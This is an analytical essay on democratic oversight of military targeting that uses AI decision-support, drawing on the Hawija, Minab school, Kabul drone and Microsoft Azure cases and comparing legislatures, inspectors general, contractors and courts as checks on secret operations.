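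The video was shot in clear daylight and lasts four minutes and 25 seconds. It shows the industrial zone flattened and damage in three nearby residential areas. It is more relevant to what Dutch officials could have known and reported at the time than to what was known about the deaths, because American investigators had confirmed within ten days of the strike that reports of civilian casualties were credible.

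In 2021 the ministry had also given the commission a video of the attack. This turned out to be a montage of two minutes and 17 seconds, apparently made for publicity the day after the strike, with the signs of Dutch involvement covered up. It left out the voices of both pilots, who can be heard in the originals reacting with astonishment to the size of the explosion. Digital traces suggest that a copy of the montage also went to the team investigating for the prosecutors. An edited record can be more misleading than a missing one, because the people who receive it may not realise they need to ask for the rest.

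During the inquiry, officials variously said that the video had never been made, that it was classified and that it had been overwritten. It was on a data carrier at an air base the whole time. The commission found serious faults in the ministry's archiving and cooperation. According to the minister's answers to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, a second commission would examine why a search in 2022 had missed the footage. The investigators, following their protocol, had destroyed their own interview transcripts four weeks after publishing the first report, so they had to reopen the case using an internal summary.

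### What secrecy protects and what could come out later

A targeting record can reveal which telephones are intercepted, how good the drone cameras are, and how confident the software must be before it lists a building. An enemy who knows that confidence level can try to stay below it. The wording of a query reveals what analysts are looking for, and exact times from many files could show when satellites pass overhead. An ally may also have supplied the intelligence on condition that nobody reveals it.

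Publication could also make records less complete. A lawyer who expects her doubts to be published may express them by telephone instead, and then even an examiner with a security clearance will not find them. This is a good reason to keep the text of legal advice secret for a long time, but not to hide the fact that someone asked for it.

A year after a strike, the military could usually release the following without much danger:

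- whether a decision-support system took part, if its use is already public;
- the age of the newest image, rounded to weeks or months;
- how long the operator had the recommendation open;
- whether a lawyer gave advice;
- the number of civilian deaths that planners expected, beside the number later confirmed;
- the approving officer's role, without the name.

The families in the hypothetical strike would learn from these items that the picture was a year old and that the review took forty seconds, but an enemy would learn very little about how to avoid the next attack. Raw images, intercepted messages, informants' identities, full prompts and confidence thresholds need to stay secret for longer.

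A fixed delay does not suit every record, because some information stays sensitive for as long as the equipment remains in use. In the Netherlands Ministry of Defence's *Nota F-16 videobeelden Hawija en missie-archivering* (2025), officials advised the minister on releasing the Hawija videos, which were almost ten years old. They were still concerned about revealing how F-16s operate, since partner countries fly them, but concluded that he could show one video of the attack once staff had removed the operational data. NL Times reports that he agreed to publish the close view of the strike, while only members of parliament saw the wider view, which shows the destruction around the target.

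## Overseers who are allowed to see secret records

The Dutch members of parliament who watched the wider view of the Hawija strike were acting as what Ashley Deeks calls secrecy surrogates, who check secret conduct for a public that cannot. In a 2020 article, Deeks judged that the surrogates American scholars usually discuss (congressional committees, courts, and leakers and whistleblowers) each provide only a limited check. She added technology companies, foreign allies, and state and local governments, because they had also come to hold a good deal of secret information. The table, which describes American practice, covers military lawyers and inspectors general instead of state and local governments because they are much more involved in targeting.

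| Overseer | What it may see | What it may publish | What it can impose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Military lawyers | Whatever the commander's staff show them, often before a strike | Nothing, because their advice is confidential | Nothing directly. The commander can overrule them, though they can report suspected crimes |
| Inspector general | All the Department's records, unless the Secretary blocks an inquiry on national security grounds and gives Congress the reasons | Unclassified reports and summaries | Nothing. It makes recommendations |
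| Congressional committees | What the law requires the Department to report, and what they obtain by request or subpoena | Open hearings and reports, but secret material only through special procedures | New laws, smaller budgets, refusal to confirm officials |
| Courts | Evidence relevant to a case, unless the state secrets privilege removes it | Rulings, without the secret passages | Binding orders, damages, criminal sentences |
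| Allies | What the United States shares, and what their own forces record | Usually nothing American without permission | Withdrawal of intelligence, bases or troops |
| Contractors | Their own product, and any data the contract gives them | Very little, because of contract terms and secrecy law | Refusal to renew, or to continue if the contract allows it |
| Leakers | Whatever their jobs let them see | Nothing secret, if they obey the law | Nothing except publicity |

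### Seven overseers compared

Military lawyers can act earliest. Before the invented strike, a lawyer in the operations centre could have asked how old the picture was. These lawyers know the law of war well but usually not the software. In the extract from her book published by the Miller Center, Deeks adds that they may be unable to tell whether the government collected some of the training data without a warrant it needed. Federal law forbids officials to interfere with the legal advice of the armed services' top lawyers, but Hegseth was still able to remove several of them in early 2025. The Intercept (2026) lists the firings among the ways his Pentagon has weakened the protection of civilians. A junior lawyer who saw this might hesitate to object to a strike.

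Inspectors general are further from operations and publish more. Their evaluators are experienced at checking whether an organisation followed its own procedures, which helps with questions about staffing or record keeping but less with why a model labelled a building a command post. They can say very little in public about a secret programme. The public entry for one such evaluation by the Department of War OIG, as the office now calls itself, lists 14 open recommendations but gives "Report is Classified" in place of their text. The entry still makes the problem what Pozen calls a shallow secret, because a senator who reads it knows there is something to ask about.

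Congressional committees have stronger powers but less expertise. Deeks describes Congress before mid-2023 as "woefully undereducated about AI", and many of the executive branch officials interviewed by the staff of a national commission on AI freely admitted that they did not understand basic AI concepts either. The committees are independent of the Department, but members of the president's party may not want to embarrass him. Members can reveal secrets in a speech to their chamber or at a committee meeting without risking prosecution. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel read from the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, at a meeting of his subcommittee and placed them in its record. Members almost never use this power, partly because their chamber can punish them and the Department may stop sharing secrets with them.

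Judges are the most independent overseers, but they can act only when someone brings a case. The judges in the Anthropic disputes could examine the Department's reasons because the injured party knew what had happened and could afford lawyers. The families in the hypothetical strike would know much less, and American courts have generally declined to rule on lawsuits over military strikes abroad. Deeks adds that judges know little about the technology and tend to defer to the executive, so they will rarely assign blame even when a case reaches them.

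Allies may have excellent engineers and analysts, particularly if they use the same equipment. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing some intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it did not want to be complicit in American strikes that it considered illegal. The US Secretary of State called the story false. If the story was true, Britain imposed a real consequence without publishing anything, but few allies can risk doing this often, because most need American intelligence more than the United States needs theirs.

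Leakers may be experts or may misunderstand what they have found, and they take a large personal risk. Daniel Hale, a former Air Force intelligence analyst, received a 45-month prison sentence in 2021 for leaking documents about drone strikes. Service members can lawfully complain to an inspector general or a member of Congress, which is safer but leaves the public uninformed. Deeks expects AI to make leaks a weaker check. One likely reason is that newspaper readers could understand a memo ordering something illegal but not a leaked file of model weights. As software takes over analysts' work, fewer people may also see enough to be troubled.

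### Contractors and the order of November 2026

Contractors know the software best, which makes them useful witnesses for Congress. Executive Order 14438, which President Trump signed on 20 November 2026, gives the White House a say in what they disclose to Congress. If a committee asked the supplier in the invented strike how its model ranks buildings, the supplier would have to notify its contracting agency and the White House. It would also have to follow their instructions to withhold communications that either considers protected by executive privilege, the president's claim to keep certain advice confidential. According to MeriTalk's *Trump Contractor Order Draws House Democratic Pushback, Raises Legal Questions*, a company that doesn't comply could lose its contract or be barred from future ones, and the order sets no deadline for officials to review a request.

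The administration says the order protects confidentiality and avoids duplicated legal work. The concern about confidentiality is reasonable, because a software company is badly placed to judge whether an email reveals advice to the president. But Mayer Brown's *President Trump Orders Federal Contractors To Route Congressional Requests* (2026) notes that the order came less than three weeks after Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and the order's stated policy is to prevent "uncoordinated disclosures". Representative Robert Garcia, the senior Democrat on the House oversight committee, called the order an attack on Congress's constitutional right to conduct oversight.

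National Law Review's *New Executive Order Puts Government Contractors Between the White House and Congress* (2026) stresses that the order concerns privileged "communications", not every record that relates to a contract. A supplier's training data and test results are hardly communications with the president's advisers, so officials would struggle to justify withholding them on this ground. The order also leaves Congress's subpoena power intact, and a company that refuses to comply can still face contempt proceedings. But a supplier that depends on the Department may wait for permission before answering anything, and that delay alone could be long enough for a committee to lose interest.

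### Six legislatures and the operations they may not examine

A committee with access to secrets may still have no right to examine a particular operation. Malik, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems*, compared oversight bodies in six democracies on five dimensions:

- whether a statute gives the body access to classified material;
- whether it can compel people to provide information;
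- whether it can meet in closed session;
- whether it can publish a finding;
- whether its mandate covers AI and cyber operations.

Malik and colleagues studied autonomous cyber operations, in which software attacks a network without a person approving each step. They did not study air strikes. Five of the six bodies have both closed sessions and some legal basis for receiving secrets, which the researchers at first found encouraging. They then asked whether each body could receive a report on a specific operation while it was being planned or carried out.

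| Oversight body | Access to secret material | Obstacle to examining a particular operation |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom: Intelligence and Security Committee | Yes | The committee and the prime minister must agree that the matter is not part of an ongoing operation |
| United States: House and Senate intelligence committees | Yes | None for covert action, but military operations follow other reporting rules |
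| India: Standing Committee on Defence | Only what the government volunteers | It has no right to operational briefings |
| Germany: Parliamentary Oversight Panel | The government must inform it but can refuse in some cases | It oversees the intelligence services, and the armed forces' cyber units are outside its remit |
| France: Parliamentary Delegation on Intelligence | Yes | The law withholds ongoing operations and the government's instructions about them |
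| Australia: Joint Committee on Intelligence and Security | Yes | The law excludes particular operations, whether past, current or proposed |

Malik and colleagues concluded that at most one body, the pair of American committees, could lawfully receive such a report, and only for operations run under intelligence law. They see the pattern as a bargain in which governments agreed to share secrets in exchange for legislators' promise not to second-guess operations in progress.

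The conclusion rests on the wording of statutes, which the researchers scored themselves. As a check, they had a language model score the same bodies three times, with a sixth question added about particular operations. All three runs agreed on 30 of 36 scores. Their scores led to the same finding, that only the American committees could receive such a report. But they exactly matched the researchers' scores only 53 percent of the time, mostly because the researchers had scored more generously. The researchers acknowledge that this check does not replace a second human coder. The written law may also be less rigid than it appears in the table. The British act, for example, lets the prime minister ask the committee to look into an operation.

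Accountability concerns past conduct, so the differences between these bars matter more than the total. A committee that has to wait until an operation ends can still question the people who ran it, but the Australian committee cannot, because its statute also excludes past operations. Malik and colleagues prefer the Canadian model, which they describe but did not score. Under that model, a minister can stop a review of an ongoing activity but has to give reasons, and the bar ends when the activity does.

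Most of the six bodies were also set up to oversee intelligence agencies, while defence ministries run most air strikes. In Britain, oversight of an ordinary strike would fall to the House of Commons Defence Committee, which has no comparable statutory right to see secret information. American law requires the Secretary of Defense to notify the defence committees in writing within 48 hours of a sensitive military operation, a category that mainly covers attempts to kill or capture particular people. The strike on the invented command post would probably not qualify, because its target was a building. The same committees receive quarterly briefings on offensive military cyber operations, but these need not describe how a particular operation was authorised.

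### Why questioning people may work better than reading notices

Malik and colleagues propose that a government notify its oversight body within 72 hours of authorising an offensive autonomous cyber operation that might affect civilian infrastructure. The notice would identify the scope of the target and the foreseeable side effects, and confirm that officials had weighed the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Because an agency could easily claim to have done this weighing when it had not, the oversight body would also have the right to question, in closed session, the technical staff who carried out the review.

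Malik and colleagues argue that a false written notice takes almost no effort, while false oral testimony becomes harder to sustain with every question. A committee can ask a reviewer when she opened the file, what she weighed and who approved her conclusion, then put the same questions to her colleague. If the review never took place, both have to invent the same details and remember them at the next session. Malik and colleagues think that at some point lying becomes a greater burden than the political consequences of not notifying at all, especially if failure to notify triggers a report of its own. They know of no direct test of this among bodies that handle secrets, and they call the claim a "design inference".

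Comparing officials' answers can plausibly expose outright fabrication, but it works less well for honest mistakes, because officials who all misunderstand a system in the same way will give consistent answers. Overseers must also be able to act on the inconsistencies they find. The Dutch commission on Hawija received three incompatible explanations for a missing video and still had to publish its report without it.

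The researchers identify another weakness. If the duty to notify depended on the government's finding about who was responsible for an operation, officials could avoid the duty by never making that finding. The researchers would therefore attach the duty to the authorisation, which has to exist before the operation can begin.

### Police patrols and fire alarms

Routinely questioning reviewers is slow, and legislators have usually preferred methods that take less effort. In 1984 the American political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz distinguished two styles of oversight. In "police patrol" oversight, legislators look for problems on their own initiative by sampling an agency's files, visiting its offices or holding regular hearings. In "fire alarm" oversight, they set up rules that let citizens and interest groups see what an agency is doing and complain, and they act when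 they receive a complaint.

McCubbins and Schwartz argued that Congress had sensibly chosen alarms over patrols, and that critics were wrong to think it had neglected oversight. A patrol spends most of its time on files with nothing wrong in them and can still miss the bad one. With an alarm, the people harmed do the searching, and the legislator who helps them gets the credit.

Relying on complaints from the people affected works well for a farm subsidy, because a farmer who isn't paid knows it and knows whom to call. It works much less well for secret uses of AI. The neighbours in the invented strike can report the destroyed building and the nine deaths, but they wouldn't know that the picture was a year old, or even that software was involved. Victims of an autonomous cyber operation might not be sure that anyone had attacked them. Legislators who rely on complaints will therefore hear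 very little about such cases, and they may take the silence as a sign that all is well.

American strikes on alleged drug boats, which began in September 2025, had hardly any outside witnesses. That November, The Washington Post cited people with knowledge of the operation in reporting that American forces had struck the boat again during the first attack and killed survivors. Committees questioned the admiral in charge behind closed doors and watched the video only after that report. In December, Congress withheld part of Hegseth's travel budget until he gave the committees unedited video of the strikes. The report led to oversight, but it depended on insiders willing to talk to a newspaper and came almost three months after the attack.

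Overseers can also start a review without a tip from an insider, although such reviews are rare. In May 2026 the Department of War OIG (2026) announced an evaluation of the targeting cycle of US Southern Command, which oversees American operations in Latin America and the Caribbean. The targeting cycle is the steps by which a command chooses, approves, strikes and assesses its targets. The evaluation could reveal careless approvals that no outsider would have known to complain about.

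Malik and colleagues hope their 72-hour notice would combine the two styles of oversight. The notice would serve as the alarm, and a committee that received one would have a particular file to examine instead of having to keep searching for problems. They leave open whether legislators would examine the file. Legislators win no votes by reading a notice about a secret operation, so a committee could easily file it unread.

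### The inspector general's review of civilian-harm policy

The inspector general's review of the Department's policy on civilian harm, dated 13 May 2026, is a good example of what active oversight can achieve. In August 2022, after years of press reports about civilian deaths, the Department adopted the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan. The plan set deadlines for better tracking, investigation and prevention of such harm and gave a central role to a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for training and analysis. Federal law requires both the centre and a civilian-harm policy, so the Department cannot simply drop them.

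The inspector general's office started the review on its own initiative at the end of 2024, according to Just Security. The review's objective was to determine how effectively the Department had implemented the plan and whether it had followed the plan's guidance and timelines (Department of War OIG, 2026). It was not an inquiry into any particular strike. Like GAO's study of the AI principles, the review measured the Department against a list of tasks the Department had written for itself.

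During the review, the inspectors changed their rating of the programme from "on track" to "at risk". They reported that the Department had lost civilian-harm staff and ended funding for a data platform, and that the steering committee in charge of the plan had stopped meeting. They warned that the Department might be failing to carry out a policy that the law requires. Army Times' *Congress clashes with Pentagon over civilian harm reduction program* reports that officials had asked Congress in May 2025 to repeal the law behind the centre. The cuts went ahead although the law was still in force. The Washington Times (2026) reported that officials had also refused the inspectors' request to observe the steering committee's meetings. If so, the inspectors could not watch the people they were evaluating at work, even though they had a legal right to all the Department's records.

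The loss of the data platform had consequences outside the Pentagon. On the day the review came out, the American commander of the war in Iran said that the United States could not corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The Intercept (2026) noted that the military had stopped funding a database that could have been used to check such reports. People in Iran had raised the kind of alarm McCubbins and Schwartz describe, but the Department had given up one of its tools for finding out whether the reports were true.

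Opinions of the review differ sharply. The centre's former chief of harm assessments called it a "whitewash" that played down how much the Department had destroyed. Others doubt the value of the plan itself. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, argued in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Can AI Help Targeteers Curb Civilian Casualties?* that a targeting system designed for counter-insurgency would probably be of little use in a much larger and faster war with a country like China. That is a serious argument for changing the plan, which Congress could do, but it does not explain why the Department could stop carrying out a legal requirement before Congress had changed the law.

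The inspector general's independence is also in doubt. President Trump dismissed the previous one in January 2025, and Just Security reports concerns that the successor, appointed nearly a year later, is too close to the administration. The unfavourable findings are still credible, because an office that wanted to please the Secretary would be very unlikely to suggest that he might be breaking the law. They also agree with much of the earlier research by the Center for Civilians in Conflict, an advocacy group.

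Publication put pressure on the Department but did not fix the problem. According to Stars and Stripes (2026), the Department replied that it had not yet made final decisions about the programme. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House Armed Services Committee, told the Army's leadership, "You are in violation of the law right now on civilian harm." In July Senator Elizabeth Warren and nine other Democratic lawmakers wrote to Hegseth that his cuts had left the Pentagon unable to meet its legal duties. The Department also sent Congress its legally required report on civilian casualties in 2025, but unnamed officials told The Intercept that 15 attacks in Yemen were still under review. An inspector general and ten lawmakers in the minority cannot restore a budget, but their work showed from internal records that a published policy had largely stopped operating, which nobody could have learned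 from the policy itself.

### Reports to Congress and the fiscal 2027 bill

Congress has ordered several reports on autonomous weapons through its yearly defence authorization acts. The act for fiscal 2024 requires the Secretary to notify the defence committees within 30 days of changing Directive 3000.09. The act for fiscal 2025 requires annual reports until 2029 on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons, and the act for fiscal 2026 requires notice when the Department waives the directive's senior review.

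These reporting duties should tell committee members much of what the public doesn't know, including which weapons officials have approved and whether the overdue revision of the directive exists. A member who receives an empty list can ask in closed session whether the services have no such weapons or have classified them as semi-autonomous. But the reports follow the directive's definitions, so they leave out decision-support systems. The Department could use software to recommend thousands of targets, and have an officer approve each one in forty seconds, without having to report this to Congress under these provisions.

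Officials could now have a language model draft such reports, since the Department already offers its staff generative AI through GenAI.mil. This could make sense because Congress asks for many reports, they often arrive late, and much of the work is copying facts from one document into another. Faster work can also help civilians directly. The Intercept (2026) describes a prototype AI assistant, developed by the civilian protection centre, that reportedly cut the time needed for civilian assessments by 97 percent during an Army exercise. The assessments could still have been wrong, since that figure measures only speed.

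The case against having a model write these reports is that the duty to report also makes an official learn what happened. An official who has to explain why the Deputy Secretary waived a review must first read the file, and may discover that the reasons were poor. A model can produce a fluent explanation from a thin file, and the official who signs it may know no more than it contains. Written notices, which are already easy to fabricate according to Malik and colleagues, would then be even easier to fabricate. Using a model to draft a table of dates and system names does little harm if someone checks it against the records. For the reasons behind a waiver, a committee would do better to insist on a named official who can answer questions without the text.

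New reporting duties depend on the defence bill for fiscal 2027, which was still unfinished at the end of November 2026. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), the House passed its version by 216 votes to 212 on 22 July. A Senate vote to begin debate had failed on 14 July, and the Senate had not taken up the bill since. Staff of the two armed services committees have been negotiating a compromise, and the talks were still under way on 28 November, according to *Congress Is Cutting a Defense Deal. Who's Checking the Strategy?* (Huber, 2026). The provisions on AI targeting and autonomous weapons could therefore survive, change or disappear with little public explanation.

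If Congress does not enact a final bill before 3 January 2027, both versions lapse and the work starts again under Democratic committee leaders. The reporting duties already in law would continue. Smith, who is in line to chair the House Armed Services Committee, has said oversight of the Department will be the top priority for the committee's Democrats. He wants more public testimony from senior officials and plans to bring back the committee's subcommittee on oversight and investigations.

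## Investigations and reviews after a strike or an allegation

In many inquiries into military conduct, the reviewers report that they found no violation. The strength of that evidence depends mainly on how likely they were to report the same thing if a violation had occurred.

### How much a clean report is worth

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a belief when new evidence arrives, makes the point precise. All the figures here are invented. Suppose a reader starts out 80 percent confident that a military complied with the law and its own rules in a particular strike. The ministry then publishes a clean report, meaning one that finds no violation. Its reviewers worked from a summary written by the unit that carried out the strike, so they clear 95 percent of compliant strikes but also 90 percent of violations. The reader's new confidence should be:

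(0.80 × 0.95) ÷ (0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.90) = 0.76 ÷ 0.94 ≈ 81 percent

In a hypothetical set of 1,000 such strikes, 800 are compliant and 200 are violations. Reviewers issue clean reports for 760 of the compliant strikes and 180 of the violations. The chance that a clean report is correct is therefore 760 in 940, or about 81%, barely higher than the 80% chance that a strike was compliant before the inquiry.

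If the reviewers can instead open the original records and miss only 30 percent of violations, they still issue 760 clean reports for compliant strikes but only 60 for violations. The reader's confidence then rises to 760 in 820, or 93 percent, even though the text of the two reports could be identical. A sceptic who began at 30 percent would move to 31 percent after the weak review and 58 percent after the strong one, so even a good review will not bring everyone to agreement.

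A ministry can also complete an inquiry without publishing the report. Suppose the reviewers with full access submit 1,000 reports, and the ministry releases 90 percent of those that find no violation but only 30 percent of those that find one. It would withhold 208 reports, half of them about actual violations. If a reader was 80 percent confident that there was no violation and then learns only that the finished report was kept secret, that confidence should fall to 50 percent.

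Nobody knows these percentages for a real ministry or company. An outsider can still ask what the reviewers could see, who appointed them, and whether anyone would have published a bad result.

### The school in Minab, February 2026

The Department of Defense has published nothing from its inquiry into the Minab school strike. But some Pentagon personnel knew within hours that the United States was responsible, according to anonymous officials involved in the inquiry, cited in the Los Angeles Times' *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026). In the first week of March, Stewart and Ali reported in *Pentagon believes U.S. struck Iran girls elementary school, killing 150* that military investigators thought American forces were probably responsible. A preliminary finding leaked on 11 March was that Central Command had made a targeting mistake with outdated data from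 the Defense Intelligence Agency, according to press reports summarised in The Week's *Inquiry blames US for deadly strike on Iran school* (2026).

Two days later Hegseth announced a formal investigation led by a general from outside Central Command. "We'll get to the truth and we'll share it when we have it," he said, according to Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026). The general's position gives him some distance, but the investigation was ordered by Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, which was itself under examination. The investigators probably had much better access than independence. They interviewed service members involved in the strike, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, and the leaked accounts suggest that they also examined the databases behind the target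 list.

The officials told the Los Angeles Times that by September the report had been nearly complete for several months. Cooper had linked the impact to an American attack when he appeared before the House of Representatives in May, but the Department's conclusions were still secret in late November, according to ABC Color's *Minab sigue de duelo nueve meses después del ataque* (2026). Common Dreams' *US Strike on Iranian School Came After Commanders 'Bypassed Warnings'* reports that Representative Adam Smith complained to Cooper at a May hearing that the military used to acknowledge such mistakes quickly, even when it needed more time to work out how to prevent them. In July President Trump said in a television interview that he doubted anyone would ever be able to explain the strike, the Los Angeles Times reported.

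The Department's silence is evidence against it, as calculated above, but the leaks are much stronger evidence. Officials with access described failures by their own side, which they had little reason to invent. But they chose what to disclose, and outsiders can't check what they left out.

The outside review came from an independent United Nations fact-finding mission on Iran, which reported on 17 September that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had struck the school in an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime. The experts concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, and that the attackers knew of a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. "Reasonable grounds" is a much lower standard than a criminal conviction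 requires, and there is no sign that the experts saw the American targeting file. Their account also differs from the leaks on an important detail. They wrote that the United States had relied on intelligence placing a senior Iranian commander at the site, while officials in the American inquiry described a building that a database still listed as a Revolutionary Guard facility. The White House dismissed the UN Human Rights Council, which set up the mission, as unserious, and the State Department refused to give the findings any credibility, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*.

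#### The number of dead

The casualty figures vary by source and date. Outlets differ even on the figure from Iranian state media. Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that hit Iranian school* attributes to state media a count of children alone, while other outlets give the same number as the total. Báo Gia Lai's *623 trẻ em thiệt mạng tại Iran trong các đợt tấn công* notes that the UN mission took its figure from the public prosecutor in Minab.

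| Who gave the figure | Deaths | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, March | 150 pupils | Stewart and Ali |
| Several news organisations, March | At least 175, mostly children | The Week |
| Iranian state media | 168, mostly children | Gulf News |
| Iranian state media, in another account | At least 168 children and 14 teachers | Straight Arrow News |
| Minab's prosecutor, April, cited by the UN mission | 156, including 120 pupils | Báo Gia Lai |
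| Press count, September | More than 150, including at least 123 children | Los Angeles Times |
| Press count, November | 120 pupils, 26 school staff, nine parents and a clinic worker | ABC Color |
| US government, March | None confirmed | Fox News |

The most detailed count is 156 dead, including 120 pupils, well below the "nearly 200" in some commentary. Amnesty International gives the same total, but several of these sources may be repeating one Iranian official's list. In March an Iranian-American journalist told Fox News that nobody outside the regime had confirmed the numbers. She also asked what 65 boys would have been doing in a girls' school, but the school taught both boys and girls. Independent investigators could narrow the range if Iran let them in. Even with these doubts, it is clear that the strike killed a very large number of children.

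#### What is known about AI

Investigators seem to have learned more about the data than about the software. According to the officials in the Los Angeles Times, the site was entered into Maven under its old classification as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and Maven included it among the recommended targets for the first day. Staff used to spend several hours on target lists, but this work now took minutes. Some people at Central Command relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated intelligence, though it is not clear why. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding problems in it, and that there is no evidence of a fault in its software.

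CNN's sources, as relayed by Straight Arrow News, described a different failure, in which the Pentagon's targeting systems carried warnings that some Iranian records were out of date but senior commanders approved strikes anyway. Two sources said the commanders did so for "expediency".

The two accounts are compatible if the warnings appeared in the databases but not on the screens of the officers who used Maven. An officer who never saw a warning can blame the system's design and poor training, while a commander who saw one and overrode it has to justify that choice. If a log of the screens and approvals from late February exists, it would probably show whether the warnings were displayed.

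It is therefore reasonable to believe that Maven handled the target and that some staff trusted it too much. Nobody has shown publicly that a model misidentified the building, that AI ranked it higher than a human analyst would have, or that anyone used a language model on its file. Amodei said that Anthropic did not know whether the Department had used Claude. It is also unclear whether a slower process would have saved the school. The civilian-harm teams, whose decline the inspector general had documented, did not review the site before the strike, and the officials could not say whether a review would have raised questions.

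Some changes have followed without a published finding. Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work told the Los Angeles Times that the functions had already caught some anomalies. Central Command tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). These may be good repairs, but outsiders cannot tell whether they address the cause. The Department has not announced that anyone lost their post or was charged. On 9 November Representative Thomas Massie, a Republican, introduced articles of impeachment against Hegseth, one of which cites the school.

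### The Kabul drone strike of August 2021

The drone strike that killed the aid worker Zemari Ahmadi and nine members of his family in Kabul on 29 August 2021 shows how quickly press evidence can overturn an official account. The example does not depend on AI having played any role. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and the military expected another attack. Analysts followed the white Toyota Ahmadi was driving for about eight hours and mistook him for a member of the Islamic State. Central Command announced that it had destroyed a car bomb and that large secondary explosions indicated explosives on board. On 1 September, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called the attack a "righteous strike".

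New York Times reporters interviewed Ahmadi's relatives and colleagues and obtained security-camera footage from the office of the American charity that employed him. The footage showed him filling containers with water a few hours before he died. Weapons experts who examined pictures of the courtyard found no sign of a second large explosion. The newspaper published these findings on 10 September, and a week later Central Command admitted it had made a mistake and the dead were civilians.

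Milley's statement was nearly worthless as evidence because the military would probably have made it whether the strike was justified or mistaken. It was wrong even though the military had much better access to information than the reporters did. Documents that The New York Times later obtained through a lawsuit showed that analysts had reported possible civilian deaths within minutes and had assessed within three hours that at least three children were dead. The public statements expressed confidence while this information was in the classified system.

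The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, then reviewed the strike. He came from outside the chain of command, interviewed 29 people and watched the drone video. His full report stayed classified, but in November 2021 he told reporters that the team had made an honest mistake, caused by confirmation bias and poor communication, and that nobody had broken the law. He also said the video showed a child in the area two minutes before the launch, though he thought it would have been easy to miss.

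Said's review deserves more weight than the first statements because he had the records and published facts that embarrassed the military. His legal conclusion is harder to assess because readers could not judge from a press briefing whether the analysts' errors were reasonable, and the Pentagon released the video only in January 2022, after The New York Times had sued for it. In December 2021 the Secretary of Defense accepted his commanders' recommendation to discipline nobody. The Department offered payments and resettlement help to the family. The main institutional consequence was the civilian-harm plan of 2022, which the Pentagon later scaled back under Hegseth.

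### What Microsoft's reviewers could see

Companies can also investigate their customers, and Microsoft did so more than once in 2025. Early that year several news organisations reported that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of the company's Azure cloud service and AI tools during the war in Gaza. On 15 May Microsoft announced the results of two reviews, one internal and one by an outside firm it did not name. The reviewers had interviewed dozens of employees and read company documents, and found "no evidence to date" that the military had used Azure or Microsoft's AI to target or harm people in Gaza.

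Microsoft acknowledged in the statement that it could not see how customers use its software on their own servers and devices, or what the Israeli defence ministry ran on clouds supplied by other companies. If an analyst had used an Azure service to translate an intercepted call, then added the caller to a target list on a military computer, the reviewers would have had almost no evidence to find. The review was therefore close to the weaker review in the invented numerical example, and the May statement gave readers who had suspected misuse in April little reason to change their minds.

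In August the Guardian, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew site Local Call reported that Unit 8200, Israel's electronic intelligence service, was storing recordings of vast numbers of Palestinians' phone calls on Azure, largely in the Netherlands. Sources from the unit said colleagues had used the archive to prepare air strikes. Microsoft opened another inquiry, this time with a named law firm, Covington & Burling, and a technical consultancy. On 25 September its president, Brad Smith, said the review had found evidence supporting parts of the reporting, including the ministry's use of storage in the Netherlands and of AI services. Microsoft disabled some subscriptions because its terms forbid the mass surveillance of civilians.

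The September reviewers had not read the stored calls either. Microsoft said it had respected its customer's privacy and examined only its own business records, such as financial statements, internal documents and messages. Smith thanked the Guardian, whose sources had information that the company could not obtain. The reviewers had much the same kind of access as in May, but the journalists had told them which unit, country and service to look at.

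Both findings could be true as worded, since the May finding was about targeting and harm and the September finding was about surveillance. Microsoft did not announce in September that anyone had used Azure to choose a target. But if the Unit 8200 sources were right about the air strikes, the May statement gave readers a false picture, even though Microsoft had looked where it could and honestly reported what it found.

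The Israeli unit lost some services, a greater consequence than any organisation faced in the Minab or Kabul cases. The loss may have been small, since the Guardian reported that the unit moved the archive out of the Netherlands within days of the August article, and sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. No officer or executive faced any publicly known penalty over the surveillance. Microsoft dismissed several employees who had protested against the contracts, some of them after a sit-in at Smith's office, and said they had broken its rules.

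### The Israeli military's account of its targeting software

No independent body has publicly reviewed the software that Israel's military used to select targets in Gaza. The public information comes from the military's statements and the testimony of some of its intelligence officers. In November 2023, the military's website described a system called the Gospel, which automatically extracts intelligence and quickly recommends targets to human analysts. The military and the officers disagree mostly about Lavender, another system, whose users described checking targets in 20 seconds.

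The journalist Yuval Abraham interviewed six intelligence officers for +972 Magazine and Local Call and published their accounts in April 2024. They said that the Lavender system rated people in Gaza by how closely they resembled known militants, and that early in the war it had marked as many as 37,000. The army had reportedly approved the system after checking a sample of several hundred names and finding about 90 percent of them correct. At that rate, about 3,700 people on the list would have been wrongly marked, though the army did not attack everyone on it. Officers said the main human check was making sure that the target was a man. Two of them said that commanders had permitted the deaths of 15 or 20 civilians for each junior militant.

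The military replied that it does not use an AI system to identify militants or predict who is one. It called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people its forces may attack. It said its directives require analysts to examine each target independently and confirm that it meets the definitions in international law.

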